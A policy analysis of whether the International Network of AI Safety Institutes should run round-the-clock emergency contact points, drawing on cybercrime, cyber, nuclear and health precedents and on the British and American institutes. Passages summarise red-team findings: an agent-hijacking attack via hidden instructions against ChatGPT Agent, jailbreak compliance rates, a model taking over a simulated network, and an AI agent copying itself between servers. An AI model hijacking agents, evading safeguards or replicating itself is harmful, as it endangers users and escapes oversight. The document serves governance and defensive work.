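Company confidentiality would keep the largest part of the message from being shared. Thurnherr points out that an institute may not even know what to ask for once a company stops confiding in it. The Future Society suggests trusted intermediaries that collect sensitive reports from companies and pass them on without names. This would help companies learn from each other's mistakes, but officials looking for a stolen model need to know which one it is.

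The institute may also have no authority to release classified material. CSIS warned in 2024 that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. Adan and colleagues suggested the same year that only institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships might exchange methods for testing national security risks. In the imagined case, however, AISI needs help from whichever country the thieves chose to rent servers in, whether or not Britain normally shares intelligence with it.

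Hazardous detail is easier to remove. Officials don't need to see the prompts or the model's answers to act on a warning that a stolen model gives dangerous biological help. But anyone who reads the warning still learns that the model is worth stealing. Thurnherr makes this point about risk estimates, which could give a malicious person a reason to seek access.

Thurnherr wrote the framework for everyday cooperation and lists three benefits of sharing: consensus, trust and greater capacity. The list does not include preventing harm in the next few hours, although Thurnherr does mention that incident reports could help other institutes prepare for the misuse of a stolen model. A government that counted preventing imminent harm as a fourth benefit could reasonably share more in an emergency than the framework's defaults allow. Before an emergency, it would have to agree with companies on a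 short standard message and decide which official may declassify information at night.

### A first attempt at ranking what governments need

The case for contact points also depends on how much governments would gain from acting together. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to assess that gain. Defence planners use capability-based planning to work out what they must be able to do in many possible futures, instead of preparing only for the most likely one.

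The researchers collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three characteristics, each with two possible values, such as whether someone intended the outcome. They looked for scenarios to fit all eight resulting combinations. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use.

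They then rated capabilities against the scenarios using three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario call for this capability, could a competent government use it in time without special preparation, and would the response fail without it? They also scored how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might cause to others, each on a three-point scale.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability gets credit for each scenario in which it is at least partly effective and its side effects are not severe. Under the "decisive-only" rule, it gets credit only for scenarios in which it would change the course of the crisis. Other rules count only capabilities that have no downside beyond the money and effort they require, only those without a substitute, or only those without a substitute in the worst scenarios.

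International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked at or near the top under most of these rules. The main exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and cutting off models in use qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination helps in many kinds of crisis, but on these ratings it rarely ends one. An alert would be most useful when it leads quickly to someone who can cut off the model.

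These results are very preliminary. The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. Any of the other 52 might have ranked higher. They say they put little weight on the specific ranking. "International joint action" is also a broad label, so even if it reliably ranked first, that would not show that governments need contact points or that the Network should host them.

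The gap between what the scenarios required and what governments could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Health and cybersecurity agencies can already do part of the work for biological threats and cyberattacks. If further ratings confirm the difference, the institutes would help most with loss of control, where governments have the fewest existing arrangements.

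Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should fix coordination first. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking existing links with companies and allied regulators, both of which cost relatively little. The scenarios contain no intelligence material, so allies could also exchange them easily. The Network's members could therefore use them for a first drill without solving the problems of the imagined alert.

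### Should a scientific body take on emergency duties?

The institutes' scientific standing comes from publishing methods that others can check, which takes months. Someone sending an alert may have an hour, and the message could damage a company or embarrass the host government. A false alarm may make people doubt the institute's next test results. If the institute stays silent and harm follows, ministers may blame its staff. Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence. Declaring an emergency always involves some judgement about acceptable risk.

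Wilkinson and colleagues argue that politicised expertise, disputes about the virus's origin and attempts to assign blame kept governments from treating COVID-19 as a shared threat. The World Health Organization was already weak and lacked enforcement powers, so it could not take charge. The Network has even less authority, and its members disagree about AI policy. An alert about an American company's model would make it much harder to keep those disagreements out of their joint research.

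The other objection is that the institutes have few staff. According to CSIS, even the more established ones had only about 20 to 30 in 2024. The people who can judge a dangerous model quickly are likely to be the same ones who design and run the tests, so putting them on night duty would reduce the research they could do the next day. Companies may also see little difference between a punishment and an alert sent to nine foreign governments, which might make them more cautious about volunteering for tests.

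Governments can deal with most of the staffing problem by funding any new crisis duties, as Wilkinson and colleagues propose, and by dividing the work. A national cybersecurity centre or crisis office could answer the telephone and contact the institute's one or two on-call experts only when a call seemed serious. Without extra money, the staffing objection still holds, especially for the smaller institutes.

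Supporters can answer the fear of politicisation by pointing to WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017. Technical experts worked together partly outside normal diplomatic channels, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was central to the British response. But Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success to the limited scale of the crisis, which let experts coordinate informally without top-level political negotiation. They also describe it as a success within countries. WannaCry is therefore good evidence for having national experts on call, but weaker evidence that an international group of institutes could manage a crisis in which governments blame one another.

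Keeping emergency duties out of the institutes' mandates would not necessarily keep the institutes out of politics either. A minister who faces an AI emergency will call the government's own AI experts, whatever their mandate, and they will have to improvise. Mengesha and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19, in which response networks took shape during the crisis instead of before it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) attributes such delays to underinvestment, which arises because the benefits of preparation are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. An institute that pays for a night desk out of its research budget is in this position, because much of the benefit goes to other countries.

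The objections are strongest against letting an institute decide on its own to issue an alert, and much weaker against asking its experts for triage. A government could separate the two roles by having a senior official sign the alert and attaching a short technical assessment from the institute that states its uncertainties. Once the danger had passed, the institute could publish its reasoning so that other scientists could check it as they would any other test.

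## Round-the-clock contact networks with and without a treaty

A further legal objection to an emergency role is that no treaty obliges the Network's members to answer one another, so any of them could ignore a call. But governments already run several contact networks that began without a treaty or still have none, and their history shows how much the lack of a treaty matters.

Round-the-clock contact networks are common. *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Dominioni, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compared ten directories of contact points for arms control, computer crime and cybersecurity. In seven, states could choose whether to name a contact point. About two people ran the typical directory, usually alongside other duties. The most common problem was out-of-date contact details, followed by states without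 the means or the will to set up a contact point, and contact points that did not respond. The people running a directory often had no data on whether anyone used it. A treaty does not by itself prevent any of these problems.

### The G7 network for high-tech crime

In December 1997 the justice and interior ministers of the G8, today's G7 plus Russia, agreed on an action plan against computer crime. They asked each country to name a contact point that the others could reach at any hour, and the network started the following March. Connection logs and similar evidence can disappear within days, while a formal request for legal assistance from another country often takes months. The contact point therefore gets the data preserved immediately, and investigators apply for it later through the usual legal channels. Dougherty, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, repeats an old description of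 this method as a "fast freeze and a slow thaw" in *G7 24/7 Cybercrime Network*.

Suppose a detective in Ottawa needs records from an internet company in Tokyo. The detective calls the Canadian contact point. If the contact point decides the case is suitable, it calls its Japanese counterpart, which tries to have the company keep the records. Under the network's protocol, members promise only their "best efforts", and they may do less or take longer if their laws, technology or resources limit them.

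A contact point must be available around the clock, speak basic English, have basic technical skills and know its own country's laws and policies. Dougherty explains that the founders kept rules and procedures to a minimum because they thought more would get in the way of cooperation. When a member has trouble keeping its line open, other members mentor it instead of expelling it.

The network had about 18 members in 2001, according to an interview in Kirk's *Cooperation in fighting cybercrime* (2006). Tonga became the 84th member in August 2018, according to Matangi Tonga's *Tonga joins 24/7 Cybercrime Network* (2018). By October 2024 the network had 101 members and the US Justice Department managed it, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024).

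Members use the network. In the first two months of 2014, the United States received more than 100 requests and sent more than 25. Most were requests to preserve data, but some concerned a danger to life. This is good evidence that governments will answer urgent calls for years without a legal duty to do so.

### From practice to Article 35

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, made this practice a treaty obligation. It opened for signature in 2001, three years after the G8 network began running, and entered into force in 2004. The drafters based Article 35 on that network's experience. The article requires each party to name a contact point available at all times, staff it with trained and equipped people, and ensure that it can communicate quickly with the others. The contact point must provide or arrange technical advice, data preservation,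 evidence collection, legal information and help in locating suspects. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, describes the convention's network as the only one whose members have a legal duty to provide such a service for cybercrime and electronic evidence (*24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024)).

The Convention also sets out what a party must do after the call. If another party asks it to preserve data, it must keep the data for at least 60 days and can refuse only on a few grounds. To comply, each party needs a national law that lets someone order a company to keep the data.

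Many countries were slow to pass a law for the quick preservation of data. The Council of Europe's *The functioning of 24/7 points of contact for cybercrime* (2009) examined a directory that combined the G8's contact points with those of the Convention. More than half of the listed countries had no such law, including some that had ratified the Convention. Their contact points could answer calls but could not provide quick preservation, which was what callers most often wanted.

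Emails to several contact points also bounced. One office did not know that its government had named it as the contact point when ratifying the Convention. Other contact points had never sent or received a request, although two of these had opened only in 2008. Fourteen contact points supplied figures for 2007 and the first ten months of 2008, when they sent about 540 requests and received about 480. The United States accounted for more than 80% of the requests sent, and most of the others handled fewer than ten a year.

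A contact point that receives few requests is not necessarily failing. Romanian officials told the Council of Europe that their police exchanged information with foreign colleagues about 1,000 times a year. Romania also handled about 100 formal requests for legal assistance in cybercrime cases, and only about ten urgent ones went through the prosecutors' contact point. An emergency line should be quiet most of the time, but that gives its staff little practice.

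The Council of Europe now checks the line with "ping" tests, messages that ask each contact point to confirm it has received them. It sends these twice a year. The Council of Europe (2023) published these results for a test on 7 June 2023:

| Time since the message | Contact points that had replied |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 35 |
| 1 hour | 42 |
| 12 hours | 59 |
| 24 hours | 61 |
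| 48 hours | 65 |
| 3 days | 67 |
| 6 days | 68 |

A later Council of Europe summary gives 30 hours as the slowest reply to the same test, which contradicts this more detailed breakdown. In the breakdown, about three in five contact points replied within an hour, and another 17 took between one and twelve hours, perhaps because it was night where they were. All 68 were legally required to be available at any time.

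The Convention does not have a reliable budget either. Its committee depends on voluntary contributions, and the project that supports the committee will run out of money by January 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). The same project helped pay for the contact points' annual meeting in 2024.

Even so, the legal network keeps growing. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counted 81 parties with contact points. The Council had held an exercise for Pacific countries in Fiji that August and scheduled another for African countries in Kenya in November. The Convention is also gaining new powers through a second protocol, which opened for signature in 2022. The protocol lets a contact point ask its foreign counterpart for help getting data from a company in an emergency,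 without a formal request for legal assistance.

The informal G7 network continued alongside the Convention, and countries that have not joined the Convention can still use it. South Korea and Singapore had contact points in the combined directory of 2009 but attended the Convention's 2024 meeting only as observers. That directory covered eight of the AI Network's ten members, all except Kenya and the EU.

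The Network could follow the same route. Its members could exchange contact numbers, test them for a few years and then write into law whatever had proved necessary. By then they would know which national powers were missing, which is hard to predict without testing.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the two networks consist of different kinds of bodies. Most of the crime network's contact points are police units, and most of the rest are prosecutors. In 2009 the Council of Europe advised against using intelligence services, telecoms regulators or computer emergency teams as contact points, partly because they cannot take the measures a caller needs. It also warned that police in one country may find it difficult to cooperate fully with a different kind of body in another. The Network's members include a standards agency, a university centre and a regulator, so they would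 face this difficulty from the start.

### The International Watch and Warning Network

The International Watch and Warning Network (IWWN) is a closer match, because it links government cyber agencies whose staff are largely technical. According to the US Department of Homeland Security, it was set up in 2004 to help countries cooperate in watching for, warning of and responding to cyberattacks. National delegations to one of its meetings included policymakers, managers of computer emergency response teams and police officials responsible for cybercrime, while the AI institutes' joint tests have mostly involved researchers.

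The IWWN had fifteen member countries when it held an exercise on 20 and 21 March 2013. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IV*, eleven took part: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, France, Germany, Hungary, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands. The organisers ran the exercise from operations centres around the world, and the participants worked through the IWWN's common plans. Participants in this series of exercises investigate malicious software for 36 consecutive hours, according to a notice from the Dutch cyber agency that CERT.at, the Austrian computer emergency team, reprinted in its *Tageszusammenfassung* (2013).

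An exercise of that length requires people to hand a problem over to colleagues who are just starting work, which none of the AI institutes' joint tests has required. The IWWN ran one without a treaty. Five of the eleven participants (Australia, Canada, France, Japan and the United States) also belong to the AI Network, so their institutes could ask their own governments' cyber agencies how to organise one.

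Four IWWN members did not take part, even though the exercise was planned. The American and Dutch accounts describe meetings and drills, which are weaker evidence than a real attack would be. They show that technical agencies can rehearse together through the night, but not how fast the IWWN shares a warning that embarrasses one of its members.

### The United Nations directory

The UN's directory of contact points for cyber incidents shows how long a network can take to set up when every country has a say in its design. A UN expert group first mentioned national contact points for cyber crises in 2013, and another proposed a directory in 2015. States agreed to create it in 2022 and launched it on 9 May 2024 (Dominioni 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). The UN took eleven years to get from the first mention to the launch, while the G8 took about three months to get from an agreement between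 ministers to a working network.

Some governments worried about sovereignty, cost and overlap with regional lists. Negotiators made progress by taking small steps and keeping participation voluntary. By the directory's launch, 92 states had named a contact point, and more than 120 had by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

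The draft rules in the UN OEWG's *Letter from OEWG Chair* (2023) let a state name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both, and list either an office or a person. In Dominioni's survey before the launch, 31 of 41 states wanted the directory to contain both diplomatic and technical contacts. Having both would suit AI emergencies, where one person has to understand the logs and another has to speak for the government.

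The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the directory and sent the first test message a few weeks after the launch, asking contact points to confirm receipt within 24 hours. A response within a day may be fast enough to stop two governments from misreading each other after a cyberattack, but an AI agent copying itself between servers could do a lot of damage in that time. The first simulation exercise followed in March 2025, and in July 2025 the states called for regular tests and exercises.

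Some states objected to adding a platform for sharing information in real time, and some did not want anyone to use the directory to judge other states' behaviour. They had not agreed on a standard message, even a voluntary one, when their working group finished in 2025. According to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*, the EU's position is that the directory helps most where two countries have no other line to each other, and should not replace existing lines.

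The directory is too new to have much of a record in real incidents, but it shows that well over half of the world's governments will voluntarily name a contact point if the commitment is small. Ten governments that already work together should be able to agree to more, including a much shorter time limit.

### What the nuclear and health treaties add

The crime network and the UN directory help a country that asks for assistance. Neither they nor Article 35 requires a country that discovers a danger to tell the others, though two older agreements do. In an AI emergency, this duty matters more than responding to requests for help, because the other nine members cannot ask about an incident they have not heard of.

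The first is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention that September. If an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country, the state concerned must notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith". It must give the nature, time and location of the accident, send further information as it becomes available and respond promptly to questions. Each party's contact point must be available continuously.

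The second is the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China was slow to report the SARS outbreak. Each country has a national focal point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. A country must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and then has 24 hours to notify WHO of anything that may become an international emergency. WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. If it asks a country to verify such a report, the country must send at least a first reply within 24 hours.

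| System | Legal basis | Contact reachable at any hour | Legal duty to warn others | Time limit for a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 crime network | None | Condition of membership | No | None; "best efforts" |
| IWWN | None | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| UN cyber directory | Voluntary measure | Not stated | No | 24 hours in the first test |
| Budapest Convention, Article 35 | Treaty | Yes | No | No number of hours |
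| Nuclear accident convention | Treaty | Yes | Yes, "forthwith" | "Promptly" |
| International Health Regulations | Binding regulations | Yes | Yes, within 24 hours of assessment | 24 hours |

States have broken or avoided these duties. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which turned out to be the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear reprocessing plant, Mayak. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country reported an accident. The amounts in Europe were too small to harm health, so a government could have argued that the Convention did not apply.

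Neither agreement sets a penalty for late notification. A government that expects blame, lost trade or embarrassment has a reason to wait, and a legal deadline does not remove that reason. An AI developer's home government would have a similar reason to delay if an alert could damage one of the country's most valuable companies.

Treaty duties to notify still help in the more common case, where officials are willing to share information but nervous about doing so. A duty officer who must notify within 24 hours does not need to persuade a minister to agree. Other countries also know exactly when a reply is late. WHO and the IAEA give every government one place to call, and both can start asking questions if they hear rumours before a government notifies them. The Network has no central office, and its coordinator has no mandate to demand an answer.

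The lack of a treaty is a weakness for the Network, but a narrower one than the objection suggests. The G7 network shows that contact points can do useful work without a treaty. The Network's members would, however, have no duty to send the first alert when doing so is against their own interests. They could partly make up for this with a political commitment that copies the time limits of the Health Regulations, preferably with the first acknowledgement due within minutes rather than hours. Such a commitment would be easier to break than a treaty, but members could agree to it before an accident, whereas the nuclear convention came after one.

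### How many people a night desk needs

A contact point needs staff with or without a treaty. Someone with a 40-hour contract is available for about 32 hours a week after holidays, illness and training, so staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people. If each of the ten members ran its own post, together they would need 52.5 people.

One desk shared across time zones would still need 5.25 people in total to cover 168 hours a week, but nobody would have to work at night. In winter, London could cover 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. local time, Washington 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. and Tokyo or Seoul 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., which together make 24 hours. Each site would be staffed 56 hours a week, including weekends, and need 1.75 people. Half an hour of overlap at each of the three daily handovers would add about a third of a post in total.

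The shared desk could receive an alert, check it and pass it on. But it cannot disconnect a server in Nairobi or wake a minister in Canberra, so every member would still need its own contact to take the call.

An on-call rota is the cheapest way to provide that person. Suppose six people in each country take turns carrying the phone for a week, keep their normal jobs and get one eight-hour day off for each week on call. The days off would add up to a quarter of a 32-hour post per country, or 2.5 posts across all ten.

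| Arrangement | Full-time posts for the ten members | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate desks | 52.5 | Takes about a fifth of a 25-person institute |
| One shared desk | 5.25, plus handovers | Cannot act inside each country |
| Ten on-call rotas | 2.5, plus time spent on calls | Slower, and someone may miss the call |
| One shared desk and ten rotas | 7.75, plus handovers and time spent on calls | Adds a step between the sender and the national contact |

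The crime network suggests that rotas are enough for rare calls. In 2009, most of the contact points that described their hours closed their offices in the afternoon or evening and used other arrangements at night. An American prosecutor was always on duty, and a Dutch police unit was on call. In Norway, a permanently staffed police desk took calls and contacted the high-tech crime specialists. If a permanent desk received ten one-hour calls a year, its staff would spend more than 8,700 hours waiting.

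Missed calls are the main risk, and they add up quickly across ten countries. If each member has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten answer is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Adding a second, equally reliable person on call raises each member's chance to 99% and the chance that all ten answer to about 90%. The second person would help less on public holidays, when both people are more likely to be away from their phones. Days off for the second person would take up another 2.5 posts.

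## The British and American institutes after their turn to security

A second person on call helps only if both people can reach someone with the authority to act. That depends on where an institute sits in its government, and much has changed in Britain and the United States since the Network's launch. These two countries matter most because Britain's AISI coordinates the Network and has the largest known budget of any member, and most of the companies whose models might cause an AI emergency are American.

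### The British institute moves to the centre of government

The British institute grew out of a Downing Street meeting in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

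According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), AISI would now focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in AISI's parent department dealt with them.

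Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. For emergencies, the partners listed in the announcement matter more: the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) also gave AISI a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI therefore has the mandate it would need to examine a Chinese model if an alert concerned one.

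Some of the ties to security agencies and ministers were personal. A description the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave of itself before July 2026 listed Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could take a test result to the prime minister herself. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that she left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. By November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A contact point needs a link to ministers that doesn't depend on who holds which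 job.

The institute gained a more permanent link in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office. The *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) reports that he also put the AI Taskforce in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. AISI's experts now work for the department that would organise the British response to an AI emergency, since the Cabinet Office coordinates other ministries and runs the briefing rooms, known as COBR, from which ministers manage national emergencies.

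AISI's government web page, *AI Security Institute*, places it in the Cabinet Office. But at the end of November, four months after it moved there, the footer of AISI's own website still named the science ministry. Outdated information like this does little harm on a research blog, but it is the fault that Dominioni found most often in directories of emergency contacts.

### Money, staff and missing powers

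AISI could afford a night desk, although none of the money announced for it is for emergency cover. DSIT (2025), the science ministry, planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million, equal to two years at £60 million, for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). A permanent desk would need 5.25 posts, about 5% of that number.

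AISI lacks legal power over developers. The government once promised to put it on a statutory footing, when it was still the AI Safety Institute (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan promised in October 2026 to legislate "wherever necessary", which leaves the government free to decide that legislation is unnecessary.

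Companies therefore choose whether to let AISI test their unreleased models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If AISI had to respond to an alert about a model it had never tested, its staff would start out knowing much less about it.

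AISI also lacks a clear way to learn that something has gone wrong. In March 2026 an MP asked how it receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI in critical infrastructure. Narayan described AISI's tests, its close work with developers and the insights it passes to other departments, but did not mention a reporting channel, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to a July incident involving OpenAI's agents, and whether those requirements were adequate.

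The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will fill part of this gap. It tightens the rules for essential services, brings data centres into scope and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Those reports will come mainly from the victims. A hospital can report that its systems have failed, but it may not know that an AI agent is responsible. The developer that does know may have no duty under the bill to tell anyone.

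### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates what the institute's staff could contribute to triage. They placed the model in a simulated company network and told it to take control. The attack had 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to carry it out.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps.

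This could easily mislead a duty team. If the model's true success rate is 30%, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). A team with an hour to advise a minister might run three attempts, see three failures and report that the model could not take over a network. The test also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it did not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected bank.

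AISI had also tested two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. In a June debate included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on the risks, particularly those from Mythos, and that basic protective measures often made such models less effective. Technical findings thus passed through a cyber agency to the organisations at risk, as they would need to in an alert, although the people involved had days or weeks rather than hours.

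The Mythos test also drew attention abroad. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Other governments have reason to want such findings early. The AI Security Institute later found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that learns of a closed model's hacking abilities therefore has roughly four to seven months to prepare before anyone can download a similar model, which no authority can recall once it is released.

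### The American institute's new instructions

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI stayed within NIST but received a new set of tasks.

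The American institute is to be industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Companies would contact it to arrange a test, rather than to report an emergency. Its mandate does not cover warnings from other governments or set hours of availability.

CAISI is also to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for back doors (hidden ways into a system) in foreign models. It coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, which have the secure communications and night staff that a standards agency normally lacks. On paper, then, CAISI is well connected.

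CAISI's last task is to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work with another part of NIST to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's view has some support, because the testing programme survived and the list of serious risks is close to the British one. The international task is the strongest evidence for Carvao's reading, because the members' joint mission statement of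 2024 contains nothing like it.

### What CAISI's agreements with developers make possible

The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, before it was renamed. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks and ways to reduce them.

CAISI's work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer and browses the web for its user, is an example of such an agreement in practice. OpenAI described the work in September 2025. CAISI's staff had early access to the agent, which helped them understand how it was built, and then attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged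 in.

At first, OpenAI's existing protections seemed to make the two flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's staff got past them by combining ordinary software weaknesses with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

That is fast enough to be useful in many emergencies, although "one business day" can mean three days if somebody finds the flaw on a Friday evening. It required CAISI to know whom to call at the company and to have specialists in both cybersecurity and AI. The case was also comparatively easy, because one company could repair its own product, both sides wanted the same outcome, and no foreign government had to act.

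CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published the same month, is harder to separate from politics. CAISI compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task.

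Those are serious findings, and other institutes could try to reproduce them. But Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Officials abroad may therefore hesitate to act on a later CAISI alert about a Chinese model, even if it is accurate.

### Four American measures in 2026

In 2026 the American government began to act on dangerous models directly, and CAISI's place in these measures is often unclear.

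On 14 May NIST held a workshop on incidents involving the most advanced AI. NIST's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sensibly advise governments to build on institutions that already respond to incidents well, and not to assume that a duty to report creates an ability to respond. They also advise against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. That advice suits incident reports but not alerts. Although NIST is CAISI's parent agency, the slides assign CAISI no task and do not identify an office that would receive urgent calls.

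In June President Trump signed an executive order on early access to AI models. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it said this was not a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). CAISI is an obvious candidate to run the scheme because it has a mandate to arrange tests with companies, but it is unclear whether foreign institutes can rely on that. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

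The third measure was compulsory. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. Four days after the order, a member of the Lords said that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The models soon became unavailable to Americans too. Another member's understanding was that the US government had acted because of security flaws in the model.

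CAISI may have supplied technical advice. It belongs to the department that issued the order and is mandated to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. But it had no more statutory power over Anthropic than AISI did. The officials who issued the order could use export law, and they did so within hours.

In the same debate, one member said AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before release, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not discuss those findings. Asked whether AISI could work closely with its American counterparts, the minister praised the institute and said Britain was "in touch with the US Government" and monitoring the situation. Nobody explained whether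 the US government had received AISI's findings before the order, or whether it had warned the British government that the order was coming.

Ministers often keep such contacts private, so the answer does not prove that the link failed. Still, AISI and CAISI have a formal cooperation agreement and have done joint testing for years. If either institute used that relationship to send the other an urgent warning in June 2026, there is no public record of it, and the other eight members cannot learn from it.

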